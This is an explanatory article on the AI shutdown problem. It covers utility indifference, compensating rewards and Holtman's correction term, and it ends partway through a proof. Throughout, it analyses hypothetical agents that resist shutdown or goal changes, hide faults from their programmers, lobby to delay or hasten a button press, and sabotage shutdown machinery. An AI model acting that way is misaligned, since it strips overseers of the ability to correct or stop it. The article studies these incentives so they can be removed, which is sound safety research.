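# Counterfactual planning, shutdown indifference and the proofs of utility preservation

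## The shutdown problem and the terms needed to state it

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to build an agent that pursues a goal competently and still lets people switch it off. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to bring something about. A machine that has stopped running can usually do nothing more for its goal, so a capable enough planner has a reason to keep people away from the off switch, almost whatever its goal is. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it does not resist when authorised people try to stop it or change its goals. The term comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

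One family of proposed solutions changes the agent's goal rather than the shutdown button. In 2010 Armstrong suggested compensating the agent for whatever it loses when someone presses the button, so that it has nothing to gain by preventing the press. Koen Holtman later developed this idea into a correction term with accompanying proofs, and then into agents that plan using a world model in which the button has no effect. All of these designs start from the same theoretical agent, the expected-utility maximiser.

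### Expected utility

At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, possibly partly by chance. A *reward function* R gives each such move a score, called its reward. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward n steps away by γⁿ. The sum of all the discounted rewards is the agent's *utility*. Because the agent cannot be sure which future will occur, it multiplies the utility of each possible future by its probability and adds the results to get the *expected utility*.

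A *policy* is the rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The *value* of a state, written V, is the utility the agent can expect from that state onwards. In the notation of Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, the value for an agent that always acts optimally is

V(x) = maxₐ Σᵧ p(x, a, y) · ( R(x, y) + γ V(y) )

where p(x, a, y) is the probability that action a, taken in state x, leads to state y. For each action the agent looks at every state that might come next, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of landing there, and averages the results by probability. The largest of these averages is the value of x, and the best policy picks the action that attains it. V stands on both sides of the equation because what a state is worth today depends on what tomorrow's states are worth. If there is a last step, one can start there and work backwards.

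Suppose a chess robot scores 10 for every game it plays, with three games left and a discount factor of 0.9. If nobody interferes, its value is 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. If there is an even chance that its owner switches it off for good after the first game, the robot still gets the first 10 points but has only a 50% chance of getting the other 17.1, so the value falls to 10 + 8.55 = 18.55.

### Why the agent resists

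Suppose the robot can also jam the switch during the first game, losing 4 points from that game. Its expected value is then 6 + 9 + 8.1 = 23.1, compared with 18.55 without jamming, so a robot that maximises expected utility jams the switch. It would do so for any loss below 8.55 points. The calculation has no term for survival. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment, makes the same point about a machine built to produce paperclips. The machine resists shutdown because it predicts fewer paperclips if it stops, without needing a separate wish to keep existing.

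*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the source of the chess robot example, applies the argument to any system that acts in the world to achieve a goal, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Omohundro defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless designers specifically counteract it, so his thesis leaves room for designs that remove the tendency. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that some adult audiences had stood up and shouted at him, although his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning and explain it to friends.

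The argument applies only if the agent's model of the world connects the switch with the later loss of reward, and the agent has some action that changes the odds of shutdown without giving up too much reward. Many present-day machines don't meet the second condition, which is why an ordinary emergency switch works on them. Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers put the switch where none of the car's actuators can damage it or block a person's hand. He considers the hard case to be agents with an open-ended capacity to build or take control of new actuators, and he includes any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection.

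Changing the agent's goal raises the same difficulty as stopping it. Suppose the owner, instead of switching the chess robot off after the first game, reprograms it to play draughts. Before the change, the robot decides how to respond using its current reward function, which gives no points for draughts. A future of draughts is therefore worth as much to it as a future spent switched off, and it has the same 8.55-point incentive to prevent the change. A partial change has a milder effect. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot resists having draughts added to its goals because it would then play less chess. Agents of this kind therefore tend to protect their reward functions, both in themselves and in the machines they build. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) later treated this tendency formally.

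Omohundro allowed for exceptions and listed three in his talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent might have a peculiar goal about its own stored reward function, for instance that the function should be zero. It might save memory by deleting parts of the function that it expects never to use. Or, in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, it might add to its goals a desire for revenge even to its own detriment, and show the change to its rivals as a deterrent. He admitted that the first two are unlikely in practice, and none of the three would much help an operator who wants to correct a mistake.

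Having the agent understand what its programmers intended does not help either. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one utility function, U, and learns that its programmers meant to give it another, U*. Switching to U* still scores badly under U. The discovery therefore gives the agent a motive to hide the discrepancy, since the programmers will leave U in place if they believe nothing is wrong.

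### From a shutdown routine to a shutdown goal

If an agent can edit its own code, its shutdown behaviour has to be part of what it maximises. A separate routine that halts the agent when someone presses a button is enough for a simple program. But in an agent that can edit its own code, Arbital points out, the routine lowers the expected score, and an agent searching for ways to raise the score will find that removing the routine is one of them.

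Soares and colleagues reject penalizing the agent for deceiving its programmers, blocking the shutdown button or building machines without buttons. A penalty leaves the original incentive to resist shutdown in place, so the agent searches for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Even if the search fails, they argue, somebody has built a machine that runs it. They compare the penalty to a cooling element fitted inside a toaster that burns the bread, when the sensible repair is to stop the toaster overheating. They therefore ask for an agent that never has that incentive.

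Their formal version has two ingredients. One is a normal goal, which the programmers think roughly right but do not fully trust, and the other is a shutdown goal, which rewards stopping safely. In the notation used from here on, these are two reward functions, R_N for before the press and R_S for after it, and the task is to join them into a full reward function R. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the combination. In plain words:

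1. If people press the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. The agent has an incentive to build sub-agents (separate systems that work for it) and successors (what the agent becomes after a modification) only if they obey the shutdown command too.
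5. In every other respect the agent pursues its normal goal.

Requirement 4 rules out an agent that hands its work to a copy without a shutdown button and then obeys its own. Requirement 5 rules out agents that are safe because they are useless. The list assumes that a satisfactory R_S can be written down, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic because safe shutdown is hard to define. Holtman later added a sixth requirement, on keeping the equipment needed for shutdown in working order.

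Requirements 2 and 3 conflict. If R_N counts until the button is pressed and R_S counts afterwards, the agent will almost always value the future with the press either more or less than the future without it. Soares and colleagues prove, for a small model with one action before the button and one after it, that the agent will then accept a loss on its normal goal to influence the press. If the reward for shutting down is too low, it will try to make the press less likely, and if the reward is too high, it will try to make the press more likely. The second case can be more alarming, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

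### The car factory

Holtman uses a toy world to study such incentives. An agent runs a car factory for 25 steps, and in each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. People at first prefer petrol cars because they are cheaper. They gradually discover the drawbacks, deliberate, and at the end of step 6 press a button that tells the agent to stop making petrol cars. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car before the press and −2 after it, and a reward of 1 for each electric car throughout. Holtman suggests reading the press as a new law against selling petrol cars and the rewards as profit margins. "Shutdown" here means that petrol production ends while the factory keeps running.

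The agent can also lobby. By giving up one car out of ten it can influence the people's political process and so bring the press forward or push it back. Each action has a symbol:

| Symbol | Action | Reward before the press | Reward after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| `<` | build 9 petrol cars, lobby for an earlier press | 18 | −18 |
| `>` | build 9 petrol cars, lobby for a later press | 18 | −18 |
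| `e` | build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| `o` | do nothing | 0 | 0 |

An *action trace* is a string of these symbols, one per step, read from left to right. The sign `#` marks the moment of the press and does not count as a step. The lobbying power is the number of steps by which a single lobbying action moves the press. Holtman uses it to summarize how clever the agent is, what loopholes remain in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist pressure.

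With a discount factor of 0.9 and no correction of any kind, the agent behaves like this:

| Lobbying power | Action trace | The press comes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | after step 6 |
| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | after step 7 |
| 0.6 | `p>>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeee` | after step 14 |
| 1.0 | `ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` | after step 25 |
| 2.0 | `ppppp>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p` | never |

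The agent switches to electric cars as soon as the button is pressed, so it meets requirement 1, but it fails requirement 2 if it has any lobbying power. The press always comes at the end of a whole step, so even a power of 0.2 lets the agent delay it by one step by giving up a single car. At a power of 1.0, the agent can keep the press one step away for as long as the factory runs, and at 2.0 it can do this by lobbying only every other step.

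In the middle row, the agent gives up twelve cars to gain eight more steps of petrol production, each worth 20 instead of 10. After discounting, the extra production is worth about 30 and the lost cars about 13, so the value of the whole run rises from roughly 140 to 157. The discount factor also explains why the agent doesn't delay the press further. To delay it by one more step, the agent would have to lobby twice more, once in the first step, where a car counts in full. Losing those two cars would lower the total by about 2.5, while the extra step of petrol production would add only about 2.3 because it comes so late.

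Holtman's agent is an exact planner with perfect foresight, because the simulator lets it run a copy of the toy world's physics. It learns nothing and makes no mistakes. The traces therefore show what the reward function leads such an agent to do, but not how often a trained system would lobby in practice. This is an advantage for studying the incentive, because no agent error can obscure it.

Designers can cancel the incentive to lobby by adjusting the rewards by hand. With the lobbying power at 0.6, Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the button press. At 2.0 the lobbying vanished, since ten electric cars then earned the same 20 as ten petrol cars had earned before the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, which violates requirement 3. Only an exact balance works, and the designers would have to set the reward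 before starting the agent. If people chose the reward at the moment of the press, the agent could lobby over its value instead. Armstrong's method has the agent compute the balancing amount itself when the button is pressed.

### What "counterfactual" means

That amount depends on what would have happened without a press. A *counterfactual* quantity is computed for a situation that someone has specified to differ from the actual one. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, explains the idea with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds up the numbers. He draws a model of the game, copies it, and changes the copy so that the red die has a six on every side. The average score is 7 in the first model and 9.5 in the second. The figure of 9.5 is correct for the altered game, and no throw of the real dice could refute it, because the altered model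 was not meant to describe the real dice.

A counterfactual is thus different from a false belief, because an agent can work out what it would have earned without a button press while correctly predicting the exact time step of the press.

In the factory the counterfactual quantity is easy to compute. When someone presses the button at the end of step 6, there are 19 steps left. Discounted to that moment, petrol cars would have brought in about 173 over those steps had nobody pressed the button, and electric cars will bring in about 86.5. The agent therefore loses about 86.5 from the press, and this loss creates the incentive to lobby.

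## Early compensating rewards and how they fail

The simplest way to compensate an agent for a press is to fix the reward in advance, as in the car factory, where only a reward of exactly 2 for an electric car stopped the lobbying. At a reward of 2.5, one step of making electric cars earns 25, compared with 20 for petrol cars, so the agent gives up two cars to bring the press forward by one step. After discounting, the earlier switch is worth about 2.95 and the two cars about 2.77, so the agent lobbies even though it gains less than 0.2.

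For their small model, Soares and colleagues suggest setting the shutdown reward to the most the agent could earn from its normal goal if the button isn't pressed. But that amount changes while the agent runs. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than the fixed reward, and the agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. If it has bad luck, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Somebody would have to recalculate the reward after every such change, and the agent already makes the necessary estimates for its own planning.

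### Armstrong's chance event

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave this calculation to the agent. His technical report *Utility indifference* (2010), which shares its title with the later Arbital article, begins with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that expects to lose by the explosion will take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects. An AI indifferent to the explosion has no reason to take that extra step, which would only make its plan more likely to fail, so if it defects at all, it will probably leave the explosives where they are.

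The designers could make the AI indifferent by giving an explosion the same utility as a successful defection, but they would need to know the utility of defection. If they knew it, they would set it to zero or minus infinity instead. Armstrong's method is meant for utility functions too complicated for people to read.

The method needs a chance event X with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement. The designers wire the explosives so that they go off if X = 1. Now take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X, and call this set E. It divides into E₁, where X = 1, and E₀, where X = 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by probability. Armstrong leaves the AI's utility function u as it is everywhere except in E₁, where he replaces it with

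u′ = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Suppose the worlds in E₁ have an average utility of 2, because the AI no longer exists, and the worlds in E₀ have an average of 10. The compensating reward adds 8 to each world in E₁, so both sets average 10. Because every world in E₁ gains the same amount, the AI still ranks those worlds in the same order. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X are the same whatever the probability of X = 1. The designers can therefore make the explosion almost certain without understanding u.

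He also noticed two weak points. If the AI works out in advance that X = 0 is impossible, U(E₀) becomes an average over no worlds, which is zero divided by zero. He therefore preferred a quantum measurement, whose probability stays the same however much the AI learns. The second weak point is self-improvement. He thought it natural for an AI with this adjustment to keep it when rewriting its own utility function, but warned that this isn't guaranteed. The AI might, for example, raise the value of defection in worlds where X never takes place.

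### From detonators to changes of goal

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied the idea to agents that learn their goals from people. Such an agent can have a reason not to ask people what its goals should be. In the paper's example, an agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It knows that if it asks, its programmers will tell it that cake is right. It will then bake one cake and value it in full, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, which it values at half weight, for a utility of 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

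Armstrong worked out a condition that rules this out. Under it, no action may shift the agent's beliefs about which set of values is correct in a direction the agent can predict. But he did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, so he returned to compensation as a rougher method.

In this version, people send a signal along a wire to change the agent's utility function from u to v. Somewhere along the wire a chance event almost always lets the signal through, but has a tiny probability of blocking it for good. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility function becomes

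v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus a constant left over from any earlier changes. E stands for an expected value, and the bar means "given that". The event u→v is the signal getting through, and u→u is the signal being blocked. The formula takes away what the agent expects to gain from its new goal and pays it what it would have expected from its old one. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v after it, and that it gains nothing by blocking the change or encouraging it. The proof requires that the agent can only ever produce a bounded amount of utility.

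Before the change, this agent behaves as if the signal could never get through, although it knows that it almost certainly will. Armstrong chose this over giving the agent a false belief that the button will never be pushed, because that belief is hard to define in basic terms and nobody can predict what a powerful AI would do with a falsehood built into it.

Compensating rewards can make the agent plan poorly for a change in its goal. Suppose the agent can produce 5 units of u today or 6 next week, but not both, and knows that its goal will change tomorrow. It waits, because 6 is more than 5. By next week it no longer cares about u, so it produces neither. It will also give up any amount of what it is going to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong calls this a feature of the setup, since indifference requires it, but he concedes that people may not want it. The agent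 also has no reason to look after the button and may take it apart if it runs short of raw materials, so he says that indifference needs other safety measures.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later treated three aims of such methods separately. The first is to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The second, "effective disbelief", is for the agent to behave as if an event could never happen. The third, "seamless transition", is for the agent to move from one reward function to another as if it had not anticipated the change. The 2015 agent does all three at once, which is why it plans so badly for a change it can foresee.

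### Compensation that depends on the press itself

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, studied a version without the chance event. In their model the agent takes an action a, people either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. Let U_N be the utility measured by the normal reward function and U_S the utility measured by the shutdown reward function. Without a press the agent receives U_N. With a press it receives U_S + f(a), where

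f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first part is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect from its normal goal if it took action a and no press followed. The second part is a penalty equal to what it would expect from the shutdown goal if a press followed.

By the time the agent chooses its second action, f(a) is a fixed number and cannot affect which choice is best. After a press the agent therefore does whatever U_S recommends, which is to shut down. To see how it chooses its first action, add up what it expects to receive if the press comes:

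E[U_S | press; a] + E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

The two shutdown terms cancel, so the value of action a is E[U_N | no press; a], the U_N the agent expects if nobody presses the button. This value doesn't depend on how likely a press is. Soares and colleagues use this to derive their main theorem, that the agent always prefers the action with the higher value on this measure. It will not accept any loss on this measure to make a press more or less likely. Before a press, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and believes that nobody will press the button.

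The same cancellation removes any reason for the agent to keep the shutdown behaviour working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If it includes a command that halts the machines when the shutdown button is pressed, it scores 100 on its normal goal, and pressing the button stops the machines safely, which scores 0 on the shutdown goal. If it leaves the command out, it saves a little time and scores 101 on its normal goal, but pressing the button leaves the machines running, which scores −1,000 on the shutdown goal.

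| Software | Shutdown score after a press | Compensation f(a) | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a halt command | 0 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 |
| without a halt command | −1,000 | 101 + 1,000 = 1,101 | 101 |

The agent leaves the command out even if it is nearly sure that people will press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so no matter how small the gain or how large the damage. Arbital attributes this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, because anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount. If the agent instead kept using today's compensation to evaluate the future, it would disapprove of its own later decisions, which will be based on a different amount, and would have a reason to interfere with them.

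The sources disagree about whether Armstrong's design has this fault. Arbital applies the criticism, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, to his 2010 report. But Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong write in their joint paper that Armstrong's version avoids this failure, although it still leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs and to take bad gambles. In his own paper of the same year, Armstrong writes that a small tweak might fix the failure to preserve the machinery for changing goals.

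Requirements 4 and 5 from the list of five conflict here. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before the shutdown button is pressed cannot also devote resources to keeping its sub-agents obedient, unless U_N rewards that. Somebody has to decide how much the agent should devote to this. The amount needs a limit, because otherwise the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Holtman later argued that part of the result comes from a model in which nothing can alter the agent's reward function.

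### The bet and the arm

The compensation has another fault, illustrated by a bet in the car factory. Suppose the agent can either build ten petrol cars, worth 20 under the normal reward function, or take a bet that yields twenty cars, worth 40, with probability 0.3 and none otherwise. The bet is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12 on average, so a sensible agent builds the ten cars.

Suppose the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button if the agent loses the bet, and that nobody else will press it. The bonus in f(a) is what the agent expects from its normal goal given that there is no press. With the arm in place, there is no press only if the agent wins, so the probability of winning given no press is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and the bonus is 40. The agent has cars worth 40 if it wins, and if it loses, it has no cars but the arm presses the button and the agent collects compensation of 40. Betting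 with the arm is therefore worth 40 for certain, compared with 20 for building the cars. This value doesn't depend on the chance of winning, so the agent would take the same bet at odds of a million to one.

Soares and colleagues, who devised this example with a coin toss, point out that the agent doesn't need an arm to get its button pressed. It can commit itself to doing something destructive after every setback, so that its programmers press the button for it. The opposite problem arises if the programmers are likely to press the button when something happens that the agent considers very good news. Those presses remove good futures from the average that sets the bonus, which gives the agent an incentive to change the programmers so that they stop reacting this way. The first case violates requirement 3 and the second violates requirement 2.

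Holtman ran the bet in his simulator with chances of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent could bet only in step 3, lobbying was switched off, and the arm cost nothing. The agent with the 2015 compensation bet at every probability he tried, while an agent with no correction bet only at 0.7.

The uncorrected agent is cautious because a button press lowers its utility. It gains 20 if it wins, but if it loses, it forgoes the 20 from step 3 and must switch to electric cars three steps early, which loses it about another 24.4 after discounting. It therefore needs about a 0.69 chance of winning to break even. The compensation was supposed to remove the agent's interest in the button, but it also removed its reason to avoid losing. Holtman ran this simulation mainly to check that his simulator reproduced a failure that Soares and colleagues had already predicted, so the result is better evidence for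 the simulator than for the theory.

### Conditioning and intervening

The fault lies in how the agent works out what would have happened without a press. *Conditioning* on an event means keeping only the futures in which it happens and scaling up their probabilities until they add up to 1. An agent that *intervenes* instead sets the event by hand in its model and leaves everything before it unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes intervention as do(). In a diagram of causes and effects, intervening on an event cuts every arrow that leads into it.

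Unlike conditioning on "no press", intervening keeps the futures in which the agent lost the bet. In those futures, the agent imagines that the arm has come down but the button has stayed up. The chance of winning is still 0.3 and the bet is worth 12, so the agent builds its ten cars.

Soares and colleagues suggested a repair along these lines. They saw a resemblance to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. Critics say the theory recommends that people "manage the news" instead of improving the facts. Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might remove the fault and left the details to later work.

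Armstrong's chance event had already achieved much of this by physical means. A quantum measurement is independent of everything that happened before it, including the bet, so learning that the signal was blocked gives the agent no information about who won. For the same reason, his 2010 formula compares a world where the agent lost only with other worlds where it lost. This protection is lost when the compensation depends on the button press itself, because the agent can link the press to almost anything.

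An agent can exploit this link under other rules too. Arbital discusses an agent that gives its normal goal a weight of 75% and its shutdown goal a weight of 25%, whatever the real probability of a press. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. It would then act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. If an asteroid had a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent could commit to pressing the button if it hit, and would then act as if it had cut the risk to 25%.

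Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing the fixed weights with the true probability of a press. The agent would look for an action that is still best given the press probability it produces. With plain conditioning, there may be no such action. Suppose a press is 10% likely at first. If the agent arranges for a press to happen if and only if the asteroid hits, the risk of a strike seems to fall to 10%. But the asteroid will almost certainly hit, so a press is now 99% likely, and it looks better to arrange for a press only if the asteroid misses. That makes a press very unlikely, so the original plan looks best again, and the cycle repeats.

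Olah and Taylor's actual proposal therefore used do() for the button, so that the agent would gain nothing from the link. Arbital reports a suspicion that this agent might misbehave in another way. Because it ignores the real connection between the button and the rest of the world, it might assign a probability of almost zero to the world it lives in.

The argument about the arm appeared again a decade later in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), an online text that reprints *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* from the web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, an imaginary computer scientist suggests one repair after another. Scaling the two goals so that they promise equal utility works only for a moment, because after the next setback the AI will want to press the button and collect the shutdown reward. According to the text, the next idea amounts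 to making the AI believe that a press is impossible. The AI then has an incentive to terrify its user after every setback, so that setbacks always lead to presses. Since it believes presses cannot happen, it would conclude that setbacks cannot happen either.

This example has the same structure as the bet, with a frightened person in place of the arm. The argument is correct for an agent that conditions on the button not being pressed. An agent that intervenes also plans as if the button will stay up, but its calculation still includes the setback, and frightening the user does nothing to undo it. So the argument rules out the 2015 compensation, but not every design in which the agent plans as if the button won't be pressed.

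### An undefined probability and an unwanted bonus

Holtman found two more problems when he moved the 2015 compensation from a model with two actions to the 25-step car factory model. His simulated agent can predict exactly when the button press will come, so in the step before it, "no press" has a probability of zero. Conditioning on it means dividing by zero, as Armstrong had warned in 2010. The simulator needed a number to continue, so Holtman somewhat arbitrarily used zero for any undefined value. The agent then lobbied to delay the press at every lobbying power he reported, from 0.2 to 5.0. He notes that no other constant would have restored the balance either.

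A real agent would seldom be completely certain that the button will be pressed, but near-certainty is hardly better. The agent would then base its compensation on the few futures without a press, which are those in which something very odd has happened.

Holtman next dropped both conditions and kept only the last action before the press:

f(a) = E[U_N | a] − E[U_S | a]

This term is always defined, and it works as long as the agent has little influence. With more influence, the agent tries to make the button press happen earlier. The traces below stop at the button press, after which the agent makes electric cars until the end of the run.

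| Lobbying power | Action trace up to the press | The press comes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `pppppp#` | after step 6 |
| 0.5 | `pppppp#` | after step 6 |
| 1.0 | `p<<p#` | after step 4 |
| 2.0 | `<<#` | after step 2 |
| 5.0 | `<#` | after step 1 |

To compute this term, the agent goes back one step and replays its last action under both reward functions. Suppose that action was `<`, whose nine petrol cars count as 18 under the normal reward function and −18 under the shutdown reward function. The agent receives the difference, 36, as a bonus when the button is pressed, on top of the 18 it has already earned for the same cars. Because later rewards count for less, it wants this bonus as early as possible. When its lobbying power is low, the agent doesn't lobby, because it would lose more from making fewer cars than it would gain from getting the bonus sooner.

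This may be partly due to the translation. The model of Soares and colleagues has only one action, *a*, before the press, so Holtman had to decide what *a* should stand for in a longer run. He took it to be the last action rather than the whole history, and he acknowledges that this was a choice. Either way, a calculation that begins before the press includes things the agent has already done and been rewarded for, whereas Holtman's own correction term begins from the state of the world at the press.

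## The correction term and the proof that behaviour before the press is unchanged

Holtman's agent starts with a single reward function that already covers both goals. Let x be the state of the world at the start of a step and y the state at the end of it. Apart from one refinement, Holtman sets the reward for the step according to the button's condition in x:

| Button in state x | Reward for the step from x to y |
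|---|---|
| not pressed | R_N(x, y) |
| just pressed | R_S(x, y) + f(x) |
| pressed earlier | R_S(x, y) |

The agent pursues R_N until somebody presses the button and R_S from then on. The middle case applies for one step, so the agent receives f(x) only once. Every state in Holtman's model contains a complete record of earlier states, so the agent can always tell a new press from an old one.

A designer can fill in f in different ways. Setting it to zero gives the factory agent that lobbies. Holtman tried several candidates in his simulator and settled on this correction term:

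f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

V_N(x) is the value that an agent pursuing only R_N would have in state x, and V_S(x) is the same for an agent pursuing only R_S. Both are calculated with the ordinary equation for V, using R_N or R_S as the reward at every later step. Adding V_N(x) compensates the agent for the normal rewards it is about to lose. Subtracting V_S(x) cancels the rewards it is about to receive from the shutdown goal, so they cannot influence its decisions before the press.

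The counterfactual here changes only the agent's goal. In state x the button is already down, and V_N(x) is the value of still pursuing the old goal. The agent doesn't need to imagine a history in which people decided not to press the button.

### A factory that never closes

The arithmetic is easiest in a simplified version of the car factory that runs forever instead of closing after 25 steps, with the discount factor still at 0.9. Ten petrol cars a step earn 20, so if nobody presses the button the future is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200. Ten electric cars a step earn 10, so the future after a press is worth 100. The correction term is therefore 200 − 100 = 100.

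In the first step after the press, the agent receives 10 for its electric cars and 100 from the correction term. The later steps are worth 100 when they begin, or 90 when discounted to the moment of the press. The total is 10 + 100 + 90 = 200, which is what the agent would have expected with no press.

An example from one step earlier shows how this affects lobbying. Suppose the press will come at the end of the current step, and the agent can give up a car to delay it by one step.

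| Agent | Builds 10 petrol cars | Builds 9 and lobbies for a delay |
|---|---|---|
| without the correction | 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110 | 18 + 0.9 × 110 = 117 |
| with the correction | 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200 | 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198 |

The uncorrected agent gains 7 by lobbying, while the corrected agent loses 2, the value of the car. The corrected agent's future is worth 200 whether or not the press comes on time, so it would also lose 2 by lobbying for an earlier press. Uncertainty about the press doesn't change this, because the expected value of its future is 200 whatever probability it assigns.

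The correction term can also be negative. If an electric car earned 2.5 after the press, the future after the press would be worth 250, and the term would be 200 − 250 = −50. The agent would receive 25 − 50 = −25 in the first step after the press and 225 from the later steps, for the same total of 200.

In the 25-step factory, the correction term pays the agent the 86.5 or so that it would otherwise lose by the press. Holtman ran this version with lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0, and got the same trace every time:

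`pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee`

The agent builds petrol cars at full capacity for six steps, does not influence when people press the button, and switches to electric cars as soon as they do. A follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), repeated the comparison at eight lobbying powers from 0 to 5, with an agent that could lobby only to delay the press. The corrected agent never lobbied in that experiment either.

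These runs are exact calculations, so they have no sampling error, but they could contain a programming error. Holtman wrote the simulator and also used it to choose the correction term, so he thought a new implementation, written without reference to his code, would be valuable. Even if the code is correct, a handful of traces from one factory can't show what happens in other worlds, so he needed a proof.

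### Why the starting point matters

The agent calculates V_N(x) from its state at the press, working forward with the ordinary probabilities p(x, a, y). The calculation doesn't condition on there being no press, so V_N(x) is defined even if the press was inevitable. The 2015 compensation did use that condition, which could leave it undefined.

The nine petrol cars that earned Holtman's earlier agent an extra bonus also add nothing to V_N(x) or V_S(x), because R_N and R_S count only new cars and those nine were made before the press. The agent therefore has no bonus to hurry towards.

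The agent also no longer has an incentive to take the bet on twenty cars or none and have an arm press the button if it loses. Holtman's term is calculated from the state after the loss, so it includes the value of future petrol car production but not of the twenty cars that were never built.

In the factory that never closes, the rest of the future is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 whatever happens in the bet. Winning is worth 40 + 180 = 220, losing is worth 180, and building the ten cars is worth 200. With a 0.3 chance of winning, the bet averages 192, so the agent should build the cars. The two options are worth the same when the chance of winning is 0.5. Consistent with this, the corrected agent in Holtman's simulation refused the bet at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5, and accepted at 0.6 and 0.7.

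From 0.5 upwards, however, the corrected agent may take the bet with the arm attached, which helps cause a press. Holtman counts this as failing requirement 3, which forbids an incentive to cause a press. In the simulation, building the arm took no resources, and the agent could not bet without it. If building the arm took resources and the agent could place the same bet without it, the agent would not build it.

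Starting from the present state does not fix every fault of the older terms. Suppose the agent could wreck half of its electric car line before the press. V_S(x) would fall from 100 to 50, and the correction would rise from 100 to 150. The agent would receive 5 + 150 = 155 in the first step after the press and 45 from the rest, which is still 200. It neither gains nor loses by sabotaging its own shutdown, so it would not give up even one car to prevent the damage. The same cancellation made the building-site agent leave out its halt command. Holtman deals with it separately by adding a penalty to R_N, the refinement left out of the three cases above.

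### The proof

Holtman wanted to show that the corrected agent takes exactly the same action as an R_N agent in every state before the press, and exactly the same action as an R_S agent in every state from the press onwards. Writing π for the corrected agent's policy, and π_N and π_S for the policies of the other two, the claim is

- π(x) = π_N(x) if nobody has pressed the button in x
- π(x) = π_S(x) if somebody has just pressed it or pressed it earlier

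These are his formal versions of requirement 5, on pursuing the normal goal, and requirement 1, on shutting down when told to.

The simplest form of the proof assumes that nothing can change the agent's reward function. Once edits are possible, Holtman needs further conditions on the agent and its surroundings. The proof also assumes that the world responds the same way to an action whichever of the three agents takes it, so one set of probabilities p(x, a, y) applies to all three. Finally, the agents must break ties by the same rule, since two agents with identical values might otherwise choose different, equally good actions. Holtman suggests choosing the shortest sequence of commands, and then the one that comes first in alphanumeric order.

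Start with a state x in which the press is already over. Every later state also has the press in its past, so the reward is R_S at every step:

V(x) = maxₐ Σᵧ p(x, a, y) · ( R_S(x, y) + γ V(y) )

If we keep replacing V(y) with the expression its own equation gives, the result contains only R_S, the probabilities and the discount factor. An R_S agent computes the same expression, so V(x) = V_S(x) and the two agents choose the same action.

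Next take a state x in which somebody has just pressed the button. The agent receives R_S and the correction term for this step, and it has just been established that everything afterwards is worth V_S(y). Therefore

V(x) = maxₐ Σᵧ p(x, a, y) · ( R_S(x, y) + V_N(x) − V_S(x) + γ V_S(y) )

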